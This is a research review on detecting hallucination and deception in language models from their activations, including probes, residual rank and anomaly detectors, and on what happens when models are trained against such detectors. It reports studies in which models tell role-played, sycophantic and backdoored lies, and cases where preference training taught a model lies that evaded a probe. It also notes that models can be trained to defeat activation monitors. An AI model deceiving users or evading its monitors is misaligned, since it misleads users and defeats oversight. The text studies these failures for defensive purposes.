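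GHOST combines its geometric features with output probabilities in a non-linear classifier, which can learn such a pattern. Mao and colleagues found that it beat other methods with access to the model's internals on four datasets, and that it matched computationally heavy methods that use only the model's outputs, with over 90% less computation. But the final classifier is trained, so these results don't show that geometry can identify stubborn errors without labels.

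### Which confident errors geometry could catch

Suppressed uncertainty is the most promising target for a geometric score. If a model answers "Sydney" without hedging but would admit doubt if invited to, its internal state may well differ from that of a model that has learned the answer. The score could detect that difference even if it doesn't show in the output probabilities. It would have to compete with inviting the model to say "I don't know", which exposed most of the apparent confabulations that Kim and colleagues studied.

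It is less certain whether label-free scores can detect errors on questions the model can answer. A score for internal conflict could detect them if the correct answer is still active alongside the wrong one. But all three methods recovered the correct answer in only a minority of the errors Ruscio and Thompson studied, and the D-Score's own test for conflict gave mixed results. A direct test would match each high-certainty error from *HACK* with a correct answer of equal first-token probability and semantic entropy, then compute the label-free scores on both. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would mean that a score detects something beyond ordinary uncertainty.

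When a model has learned a falsehood as fact, these scores have nothing to detect, because its activations contain no suppressed uncertainty or competing answer. A score might still flag the error because of its subject or wording, but it would also flag true answers that share those features. Catching such errors reliably requires evidence from outside the model.

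## Deliberate deception

A model that lies has the correct answer available, so a score for internal conflict has something to detect. Nyoma makes the strongest claim that such a score works, reporting a label-free method that picked out the lie from every pair of answers tested. However, the two answers in a pair differed in more than whether the model was lying, which could also explain the result.

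### Residual rank

The method uses the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the matrix with one row per token. Residual rank is the share of their sum that lies outside the eight largest:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

Suppose the activations for a ten-token text at one layer have the singular values 10, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first eight add up to 24 of the total 26, so the residual rank is 2/26, or 0.077. Nyoma averages the residual rank over all layers. The reasoning, similar to that behind the D-Score, is that a lying model represents both the truth and the lie, so its activations should spread over more directions.

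The first experiment used two GPT-2 models, with 117 and 345 million parameters, and simple factual questions, 25 for training and 20 held out. At each size, Nyoma compared the model that lies only after a trigger word with the "naive liar", which never learned the right answers. These are the average residual ranks on the held-out questions:

| Condition | Trigger in the prompt | Answer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
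|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | no | right | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Deceptive | yes | wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | no | wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The naive liar gives the same wrong answers as the deceptive model but scores about the same as the honest one, so a wrong answer alone doesn't raise the score. Nyoma attributes the deceptive model's higher score to conflict between its answers and the model's knowledge. The deceptive response scored higher in all 25 pairs for each model, but some of those pairs may have come from the training set, since Nyoma held out only 20 questions.

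Nyoma then ran a similar test on three instruction-tuned models without further fine-tuning. In the role-play prompt, the model was told that a certain fact was wrong in the story and that it should stay in character. Nyoma kept only the questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly in the role-play.

| | Honest answers | Role-played lies | Lie scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
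| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 34 of 34 |

On Phi-3-mini, even the lowest-scoring lie scored above the highest-scoring honest answer, which gives an AUROC of 1.0.

These prompts supplied the falsehood, so Nyoma also had models invent falsehoods themselves. In a bluffing game, the model had to make the user believe something false in order to win. Qwen2.5-7B knew the answer and lied on 24 of 35 questions, and Phi-3-mini did so on 11 of 35. Every lie scored higher than the model's answer to the same question in a cooperative game, where it helped a teammate, and the AUROC was again 1.0. The AUROC stayed at 1.0 when the bluffing prompt also told the model to sound natural to avoid suspicion. The scores rose with this prompt, though Nyoma cautions that it was longer.

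### The prompts differ too

In the GPT-2 experiment, only one condition has high scores, and it is also the only one with the trigger in its prompt. A few extra tokens can change residual rank a great deal. If all singular values were equal, a text of *L* tokens would score 1 − 8/L, which is 0.11 for 9 tokens and 0.33 for 12. Real singular values are less equal, but extra tokens still raise the score. In the ten-token example, two more tokens that each add a singular value of 1 would raise the score from 0.077 to 0.143, and a third would raise it to 0.172. A trigger of two or three tokens could therefore produce about the difference between 0.076 and 0.165 in that example without any deception.

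This matters only if the matrix includes the prompt's tokens. It apparently does, because Nyoma writes that lengthening the shorter prompt equalises the size of the matrix. The sizes would be exactly equal only if the answers were equally long or the matrix left them out. If the matrix left out the answers, the score would compare two sets of instructions before the model had answered either. Testing the naive liar can't rule this out because that model was never given the trigger. Testing a third model, trained to ignore the trigger and answer correctly, could rule it out.

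Nyoma controlled for length in one test, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 20 geography questions. Repeating "Note:" before the honest prompt until it was as long as the role-play prompt raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179. The lies averaged 0.238, and each still scored higher than its honest counterpart, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. But copies of one word tend to have similar activations, so they add less variety than role-play instructions, which introduce new words and a new subject. A closer match would be an equally long role-play prompt that asks for the true answer.

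The cooperative game comes closer to that, since its prompts were almost as long as the bluffing ones. But all the honest answers came from one wording and all the lies from another. If the bluffing instructions raise residual rank for some reason other than deception, they probably do so for almost any question, so a result of 24 out of 24 would be unsurprising. The p-value for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 × 10⁻⁸, shows that the two conditions differ reliably across questions, but the experiment compares only two wordings.

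The discarded questions might provide a better test. The model may have known the answer to some of them and given it despite the game. Those replies would share the bluffing prompt but contain no lie, so a lower residual rank in them would be much stronger evidence of a deception signal.

Another of Nyoma's experiments hints that the role-play setting accounts for a large part of the difference between lying and honest activations. Nyoma averaged this difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B and added it to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions. In eight tests, this never produced a plausible false answer. At high strength, it produced text that reads like fiction, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. A direction taken from the bluffing game did no better.

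Residual rank also rises when a model hallucinates. On Phi-3-mini, it averaged 0.198 for hallucinations and 0.117 for honest answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 0.227 for hallucinations, between the averages for honest answers and lies. Nyoma acknowledges that, on the smallest model, the score may not distinguish deception from uncertainty unless it is used to compare two answers to the same question.

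### Judging a pair and judging one answer

Comparing two answers to the same question is easier than judging a single answer, because the question's effect on the score cancels out. Suppose honest answers to five questions score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and lying always adds 0.03. The lie scores higher in all five pairs, but the AUROC across questions is only 0.60.

Nyoma's AUROCs of 1.0 are stronger than this because they also compare lies with honest answers to other questions, but they still come from fixed prompts. A user checking one answer from a deployed model would need a threshold that held across prompts of every length and subject, but repeating "Note:" was enough to move the honest average by 0.019. Each model would also need its own threshold, since the honest average was 0.198 on one model and 0.117 on another.

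### Are deceptive choices less stable?

Deceptive responses might also be detectable by how easily they change. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and the person praised would lose a raise of $1,000 to $100,000 by correcting the mistake. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

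The team at Google DeepMind then reworded the dilemmas, sampled fresh reasoning, or added a little random noise to the activations as the model reasoned. With each method, deceptive choices became honest far more often than honest ones became deceptive. Yuan and colleagues call deception "metastable", meaning that it lasts only until a small disturbance ends it. They propose that deceptive choices occupy smaller regions of activation space than honest ones.

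A simpler explanation is that the models usually preferred honesty. Even without reasoning, the honest option was more probable about 80% of the time. Suppose a model makes 800 honest and 200 deceptive choices, and a second run gives the same totals. If 100 deceptive choices became honest, 100 honest ones must have become deceptive, so half of the deceptive choices flipped but only an eighth of the honest ones. Any choice that a model makes 20% of the time would show the same fourfold difference under resampling, whether or not it involves deception.

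Interpolation seems to be a more direct test of the geometry. Yuan and colleagues took pairs of responses that made the same kind of choice with the same letter, A or B, and recorded the last-layer activation just before the letter. They moved in small steps from one activation to the other and checked whether the letter's probability stayed above 0.5. They also measured the cosine similarity between the two activations.

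| | Honest paths that stayed above 0.5 | Deceptive paths that stayed above 0.5 | Similarity, honest pairs | Similarity, deceptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Honest and deceptive paths differ clearly in two of the four models. In the other two, they differ only slightly, and only under heavy noise. With noise about as large as the activations themselves, 89.6% of honest and 85.4% of deceptive paths survived on Qwen3 4B, a difference of eight paths out of 192. On Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 99.7% and 98.7%.

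Yuan and colleagues take the drop on Gemma 3 12B as a sign that its deceptive region has holes or consists of separate islands. That seems unlikely if the last-layer activation goes straight to the output step. The boundaries between tokens are flat there, and the region where one token has a probability of at least 0.5 is convex, so a straight path between two points in the region stays inside it. Without noise, the letter's probability could fall below 0.5 along a path only if it was already below 0.5 at one end, which would mean that some deceptive choices were less certain from the start. Olmo's figures are consistent with this, since the letter's probability averaged 0.66 on deceptive paths and 0.98 on honest ones.

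However, uncertainty about the final choice can't fully explain the instability. In a sample of responses from Gemma 3 27B, the model gave its final choice a probability above 0.9 whether it was honest or deceptive. The instability in those responses must come from the reasoning, which could have led to the other choice on another run. Consistent with this, noise mostly had no effect when the models answered without reasoning.

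Yuan and colleagues also tracked which option Gemma 3 4B favoured after each sentence of its reasoning. They used equal numbers of switches from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest, which removes the simplest effect of the model's preference for honesty. The model favoured the deceptive option for shorter stretches than the honest one, even when it finally chose to deceive. But it favoured options it later rejected for about equally long, whether they were honest or deceptive. A comparison with neutral choices of equal probability would show whether any of the instability is specific to deception.

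The experiment also measures advice. A model that openly recommends accepting undeserved praise is proposing that someone else deceive, but it may be giving the user its sincere opinion. A model that told the same lie every time would look perfectly stable.

### Looking for anything unusual

Anomaly detectors learn what a model's activations look like on trusted inputs and flag activations that differ, so they need no examples of deception. Researchers still need examples to test the detectors. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings, so researchers use backdoors, which are behaviours a model has learned to show in response to a trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses models whose anomalous behaviour comes from faulty rules of thumb,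 not intentional deception.

*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) tested label-free detectors on ordinary backdoors and on "deceptive" ones, which were trained to look normal to a monitor. Some detectors did much worse on the deceptive backdoors, while others did about as well or better.

A detector that works on backdoors may not work on lies, because a backdoor trigger can be unusual in itself, while a lie may use everyday words about an everyday subject. A detector that flags unusual activations would also flag honest answers to unusual questions.

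### Showing that the model believes otherwise

Smith and colleagues use examples of animals and people to illustrate that misleading others isn't always deliberate. A stick insect misleads predators simply by how it looks. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Only the poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think, is clearly deceiving strategically.

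One way to tell habit from strategy is to change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at a sceptical owner, it is probably acting from habit. Nyoma's GPT-2 models, which learned to give fixed wrong answers after a trigger, seem much closer to the dog's habit than to the poker player's strategy. A detector that works on them might miss strategic lies, which could involve different processing.

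A model's beliefs are also hard to establish. Researchers usually ask a question in a neutral setting, treat the answer as the model's belief, and count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. This method fails if the second prompt changes the belief. After Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been as sincere as its other answers. Follow-up questions don't settle whether a model is lying, since a lying model can also answer them consistently.

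Observers can often infer what a person or animal believes from its actions because they have a fair idea of its goal, but a language model's beliefs and goals may both be unknown. In one test, a user said that the correct answer to a virology question would help make a biological weapon, and asked for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A strategic liar would be unlikely to admit this, so the model may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and following the format. Smith and colleagues allow that it may instead have tried to deceive the user and failed to suppress its usual disclaimer.

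A model's written reasoning can give clearer labels, since it sometimes includes an explicit plan to mislead. But a detector tested only on such cases might be responding to the words of the plan. It could then miss deception when the plan isn't written down, which is when internal detectors are needed most.

A model fine-tuned to lie may not believe that what it says is false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cooney and colleagues, who found that existing models fine-tuned to lie often didn't hold the belief they denied. Cooney and colleagues built new models whose beliefs they had verified. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models, but a monitor that read the models' reasoning still performed well. Some published detection results may therefore come from models that had no hidden belief to detect.

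### Role-play

Most tests get models to lie by assigning them a role, because assistants rarely lie otherwise. Smith and colleagues examined prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. In one, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When asked who would most likely write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher. False statements made while playing a role aren't lies to the user, so a detector that didn't flag them might be working correctly.

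von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, take a more practical view. They count a role-played statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a normal assistant, because a falsehood can harm users whatever the reason for it. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. Half were true answers from the normal assistant, and half were false answers from 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

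In this dataset, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. To remove that clue, von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt and tested the probes again. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B. All the probes were trained with labels and differ mainly in their training data.

| AUROC | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
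|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that had seemed to work well performed below chance once the prompts matched. The fourth probe still worked well, probably because its training pairs shared a prompt.

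The last column comes from a test in which the true answer violates an instruction. For example, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". Scores near zero mean that a probe ranks the false answer that follows the instruction as more truthful. The new probe avoids this because its training data included prompts that required false answers. Its perfect score on this test is therefore expected, and its 0.976 on the characters is more informative.

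Nyoma's experiments resemble the first column, since each lie follows a prompt to lie. A simple test of residual rank would place a true and a false answer after the same role-play prompt. The false answer would still comply with the prompt, so a second test would need a prompt to tell the truth.

### Different kinds of lie

A signal that detects one kind of lie may miss another. Ying and colleagues tested sycophantic lies by asking Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then repeating them with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. Probes that were good at separating true from false statements scored close to chance on these lies, but a probe trained on sycophantic lies detected them almost perfectly.

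Training a model to be an assistant seems to widen this gap. Probes trained on plain statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the instruction-tuned version. A detector that works on a base model may therefore be less useful on the tuned version that people use.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and exaggeration. On ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a standard deception probe averaged 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the choice used the test labels. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching the probe to the type of deception can help when the type is known in advance.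 The largest gain was on lies about known facts told under pressure, where the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697. On a game that told the model to convince the user of something false, the standard probe already scored 0.984.

The activations often contain the missing information. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared a general probe with one trained on the same kind of lie it would be tested on. These are the results for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, read about two-thirds of the way through the network:

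| AUROC | General probe | Probe trained on this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity or property | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The matched probes also had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Even so, the general probe's score of 0.13 is far enough below 0.5 to show that it detected something that separates these lies from honest answers. It ranked them in the wrong order, and a user without labels could not have known that.

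### Lies in the same words as the truth

Al Zami and colleagues offer an explanation for such reversals. When Llama-3.3-70B lied about hazardous questions, 125 of its 139 lies were denials such as "I do not know the answer", compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Any score that responds to that wording will therefore look very good or very bad, whether or not it detects lying.

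Their own method needs no labelled lies. The model plays a set of deceptive characters and a set of honest ones, and the difference between the two groups' average activations gives a "persona direction". Averaged over five kinds of lie, the method scored 0.899 on Llama, compared with 0.778 for a supervised probe at the same layer. It scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.762 on Mistral-Small, but only 0.441 on Qwen2.5-72B. The method has the best label-free result in this literature on lies from a broad benchmark, but its failure on Qwen shows that relying on it with an untested model would be risky.

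To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest denials that used the same words. For the same purpose, they built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They gave every question the same scripted denial and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. As a control, they scored the answers along 1,000 random directions and recorded the level that only one in 40 of those directions exceeded.

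| AUROC, matched wording | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Exceeded by 1 in 40 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

On Llama, a random direction can reach an AUROC of 0.72 by chance, so a score with that AUROC may not be useful. One reason may be that the lies and honest denials answer different questions, so a direction that responds to the subject of the question can partly separate them. When the wording was not matched, random directions could reach 0.926 on this kind of lie. Few studies of label-free scores report a comparison with random directions.

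The knowledge direction is more promising because it targets a specific kind of lie, in which a model denies being able to answer a question that it can answer. It beat the random directions clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen. The Gemma test had only 34 lies, too few to decide. The direction did less well on models fine-tuned to hide the user's gender. It scored 0.861 on Llama, a little above the random level of 0.824, but 0.440 on Mistral. It also doesn't cover lies in which a model gives a false answer, such as "Sydney", instead of denying that it knows the answer.

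Even the better directions miss most lies when false alarms have to be rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors Al Zami and colleagues checked caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, a detector with those rates would catch 47 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms would be correct.

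## Training against a geometric detector

Using a detector to choose the best of several answers, or to train the model to score better, can make it unreliable. A score that merely correlates with falsehood also responds to other properties of an answer, so optimizing the score can produce answers that score well because of those properties but are still false. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

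Selecting answers by their score is the mildest form of this pressure. Ordinary training can also shift the activations as a side effect. Training that directly rewards a low score exerts the strongest pressure.

### Picking the best-scoring answer

Suppose a score adds up the model's uncertainty over all the tokens in an answer, and a low total is a good sign. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model gives three kinds of reply:

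| Reply | Share of replies | Tokens | Uncertainty per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 60% | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | 35% | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| "Not sure" | 5% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Every false answer scores higher than every true one, so on a test that leaves out refusals the AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But "Not sure" has the lowest score of all. If an operator samples several replies and keeps the one with the lowest score, these are the chances of ending up with each:

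| Replies sampled | Canberra | Sydney | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 3 | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| 10 | 60% | under 1% | 40% |
| 32 | 19% | under 1% | 81% |

Selecting the best-scoring reply from a few samples gives the operator the true answer much more often. With ten samples, however, the operator gets it no more often than with one, because a larger set is more likely to include a rare reply that scores well for the wrong reason.

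*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) describes the same hidden length penalty in rewards that sum entropy over tokens, and notes that averaging instead removes it. Averaging would rank "Not sure" last in this example.

Selection can work well with a good enough signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 256 corrections for each claim that Gemma-3-12B-IT had probably got wrong, and chose among them using probes trained on labelled corrections. The success rate kept rising up to 256 samples, where it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma rated the corrections itself. The closest label-free test is Phillips and colleagues' rule, which keeps the least suspicious of 20 answers. Its results ranged from a large improvement to a slight loss.

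### Training for other goals

Training can disturb a detector even when the detector plays no part in the training. For example, local intrinsic dimension tended to rise during instruction tuning even as accuracy improved. Chat training also made Ying and colleagues' probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies. Their AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and by slightly less in the 70-billion-parameter one. The directions for sycophantic lies and plain falsehoods were also further apart after chat training.

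Nobody had trained these models to evade a probe. A developer would still need labelled answers to recheck a detector's settings after each round of training.

### Honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps decide which answers a model learns to prefer. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicts the facts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The background facts include a glitch that showed unsuitable content to underage users, and the deceptive reply denies that anything happened.

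The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on 5% of the examples, with labels, to detect lies from the last token's activation in the middle layer.
2. Simulate raters who prefer a lie unless the probe flags it. An unflagged lie is worth 2, a truthful reply 1 and a flagged lie −1.
3. Train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting preferences.
4. Have GPT-4o judge how many of the trained model's replies are deceptive.

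They compared two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of replies in the dataset. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes its own replies, and training reinforces those that a separate reward model rates highly. Three of the trained models gave these results on a sample of 100 prompts:

| Method | Share of lies the probe caught | Deceptive replies after training |
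|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped above 85% once the probe detected fewer than about three-quarters of lies. With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

GRPO training must have favoured the particular lies that the probe missed, because the models learned to lie even though indiscriminate lying would have earned less than honesty. If the probe catches a share *s* of lies, indiscriminate lying earns 2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s on average, which exceeds the reward of 1 for honesty only if *s* is below one-third. At a detection rate of 70%, it would earn −0.1.

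Three conditions led to honesty. The first was a sensitive probe, and Cundy and Gleave recommend one that catches more than 90% of lies. The second was less exploration, as in DPO, where the model doesn't generate replies during training. The third was a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought deception close to zero, while weakening it produced undetected lies about 90% of the time. The penalty presumably helps only if the starting model is honest, as this one mostly was after its chat training.

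These thresholds come from one dataset and small models, so they may not apply in other settings, but they are still discouraging for label-free scores. If the D-Score caught only 18% of lies, the same share it catches of passages with errors, these rewards would favor even indiscriminate lying.

### Activation signals as rewards

Work from 2026 is more encouraging about ordinary hallucination, although most of it uses supervised signals. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. One pair of probes finds claims and flags those that are probably false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and a second pair of probes grades the retraction or correction. Those grades contribute to the reward.

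The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which seemed to reduce false claims in the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The average number of checkable claims per answer barely changed with training, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the trained model's share of the reduction didn't come from making fewer claims overall.

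Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, used a signal closer to the geometric scores, namely the lengths of the vectors that attention heads produce. A small network turns these lengths into a risk score, and the reward is a weighted measure of overlap with the reference answer minus the weighted risk score. On RAGTruth, 21.2% of the trained Qwen3-8B system's answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for the best competing system. The two systems differ in more than the risk score, so the risk score may not account for the whole gap. The network was trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers and reached an AUROC of only 0.76 on them.

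Whether a probe still works after training depends partly on how training uses its score. Using the score as a reward makes texts with bad scores less likely, while passing gradients through it directly changes the activations the model produces for a given text. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used supervised signals for behaviours such as cheating on tasks and giving harmful answers. The original probe remained largely reliable when no gradients passed through its score, but became much less reliable when they did. In most settings, a newly fitted linear probe could recover the information about the behaviour. Monitoring also held up better when the reward came from a frozen copy of the starting model than when it came from probes updated throughout training.

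A label-free score can't be repaired in the same way, because a fixed formula has nothing to refit except its layer, orientation and threshold.

### A label-free reward

At least one paper, *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses a label-free geometric score as a reward. The method samples a group of answers to each problem and takes the final-layer activation of each answer's last token. It scales these vectors to length one and finds the group's centre, giving less weight to outliers. Answers closer to the centre get a higher reward. In one set of 1,000 attempts at a mathematics problem, the 913 correct answers were on average about four times closer to the centre than the incorrect ones.

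The centre indicates the correct answer only if most answers are right, as they were in that example. The method also rescales the rewards so that the answer closest to the centre always gets 1 and the farthest gets 0, even if every answer in the group is wrong.

With Qwen3-4B, this reward led to 82.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 79.9% for training on known correct answers. Some of the other comparisons look unreliable. On MATH, Qwen3-1.7B reached only 42% when trained on known correct answers but 66% with GPT-4o as a judge, which suggests a problem with the known-answer baseline. Across five broader benchmarks, average accuracy rose after training for the two larger models but fell from 39.5% to 37.2% for the smallest.

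These tests measured reasoning accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work. Apparently no one has trained a model with a label-free geometric score as the reward and then checked whether the model became more honest. Nyoma tested residual rank with instructions to avoid suspicion, but that test changed only the prompt, not the model's weights.

Results from related rewards, based on agreement and confidence, suggest how training against a geometric detector could go wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and rewarded whichever answer was most common among the model's samples. At first, this worked as well as training on the correct answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, performance collapsed after about 1,000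 steps.

He and colleagues show that this reward makes the majority answer more dominant, whether or not it is correct. If its current share is *p*, the largest possible share after one update is

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, a model that says "Sydney" 60% of the time could reach 80%, 92% and 97% after three such updates. Actual updates are smaller, but they go in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward, only three answers switched between right and wrong. On the other 22, training simply strengthened the model's initial preference.

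Among other confidence rewards, rewarding an answer's total probability led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition, even when the entropy was averaged over tokens. So averaging fixes the "Not sure" example but doesn't make the score safe to train on.

### When a score can withstand pressure

A detector stays reliable when a model is trained against it only if the model can't lower the score without making its answers more truthful. Computer-checked proofs come close to this standard, because a proof passes only if each step is valid. None of the six families of geometric scores meets it.

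Local intrinsic dimension (LID) and HaloScope depend on where an answer lies relative to other answers, so they can favour typical answers over true ones. Researchers had earlier proposed LID for detecting manipulated images, but it failed later tests that targeted it. Scores for spread and rank vary with length, repetition and style. Norms vary with word frequency, and movement between layers can have opposite meanings in different models. Disagreement among samples falls as a model becomes more consistent, even if it is consistently wrong. Many features besides truth can satisfy the consistency loss of CCS.

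Topological divergence may come closest when the prompt contains the evidence, because a faithful answer has to draw on that evidence. But a model can attend closely to a passage and still misreport it.

A detector's high accuracy before training does not guarantee that it will work well during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared real detectors with simulated ones that made random errors, in a coding task where the model could cheat. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Unlike random errors, the errors of geometric scores are highly patterned, so a model can learn the pattern.

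According to the survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), researchers have shown that models can also be deliberately trained to defeat monitors of their activations.

### Keeping a detector for audits

If a developer trains a model against a detector and the alarms stop, the model may have become honest or the detector may have stopped working. That detector can't distinguish the two outcomes. A detector that wasn't used in the training can provide separate evidence, and Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping one in reserve.

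Prasad and colleagues partly followed this approach. They used probes to flag false claims but left those probes out of the reward. After training, 85% to 88% of the flags were correct, and the probes caught 56% to 61% of the false claims. Prasad and colleagues caution that further training might change how well their safeguards work.

A detector held out of training is most useful if it misses different lies from the detector used in training. Two probes trained on the same examples may well miss the same lies. A label-free score isn't fitted to those examples, so it could be a more independent check, but it would first have to detect lies reliably in a model that hasn't been trained against a detector.

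Keeping a detector out of training means giving up a signal that might have made the model more accurate. For ordinary factual errors, that may be too great a loss, since developers can check a sample of answers against outside sources to see whether training helped. The case for keeping the detector out of training is much stronger for deception, because outside evidence of what a model believes is scarce.

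Repeated audits can also select for deceptive models that the audit misses. Suppose an audit misses a deceptive model 10% of the time, and a developer keeps retraining and testing until a model passes. If every attempt produces a deceptive model and the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that one passes within ten attempts. After a failed audit, the developer should therefore look for the cause of the deception before training another model.
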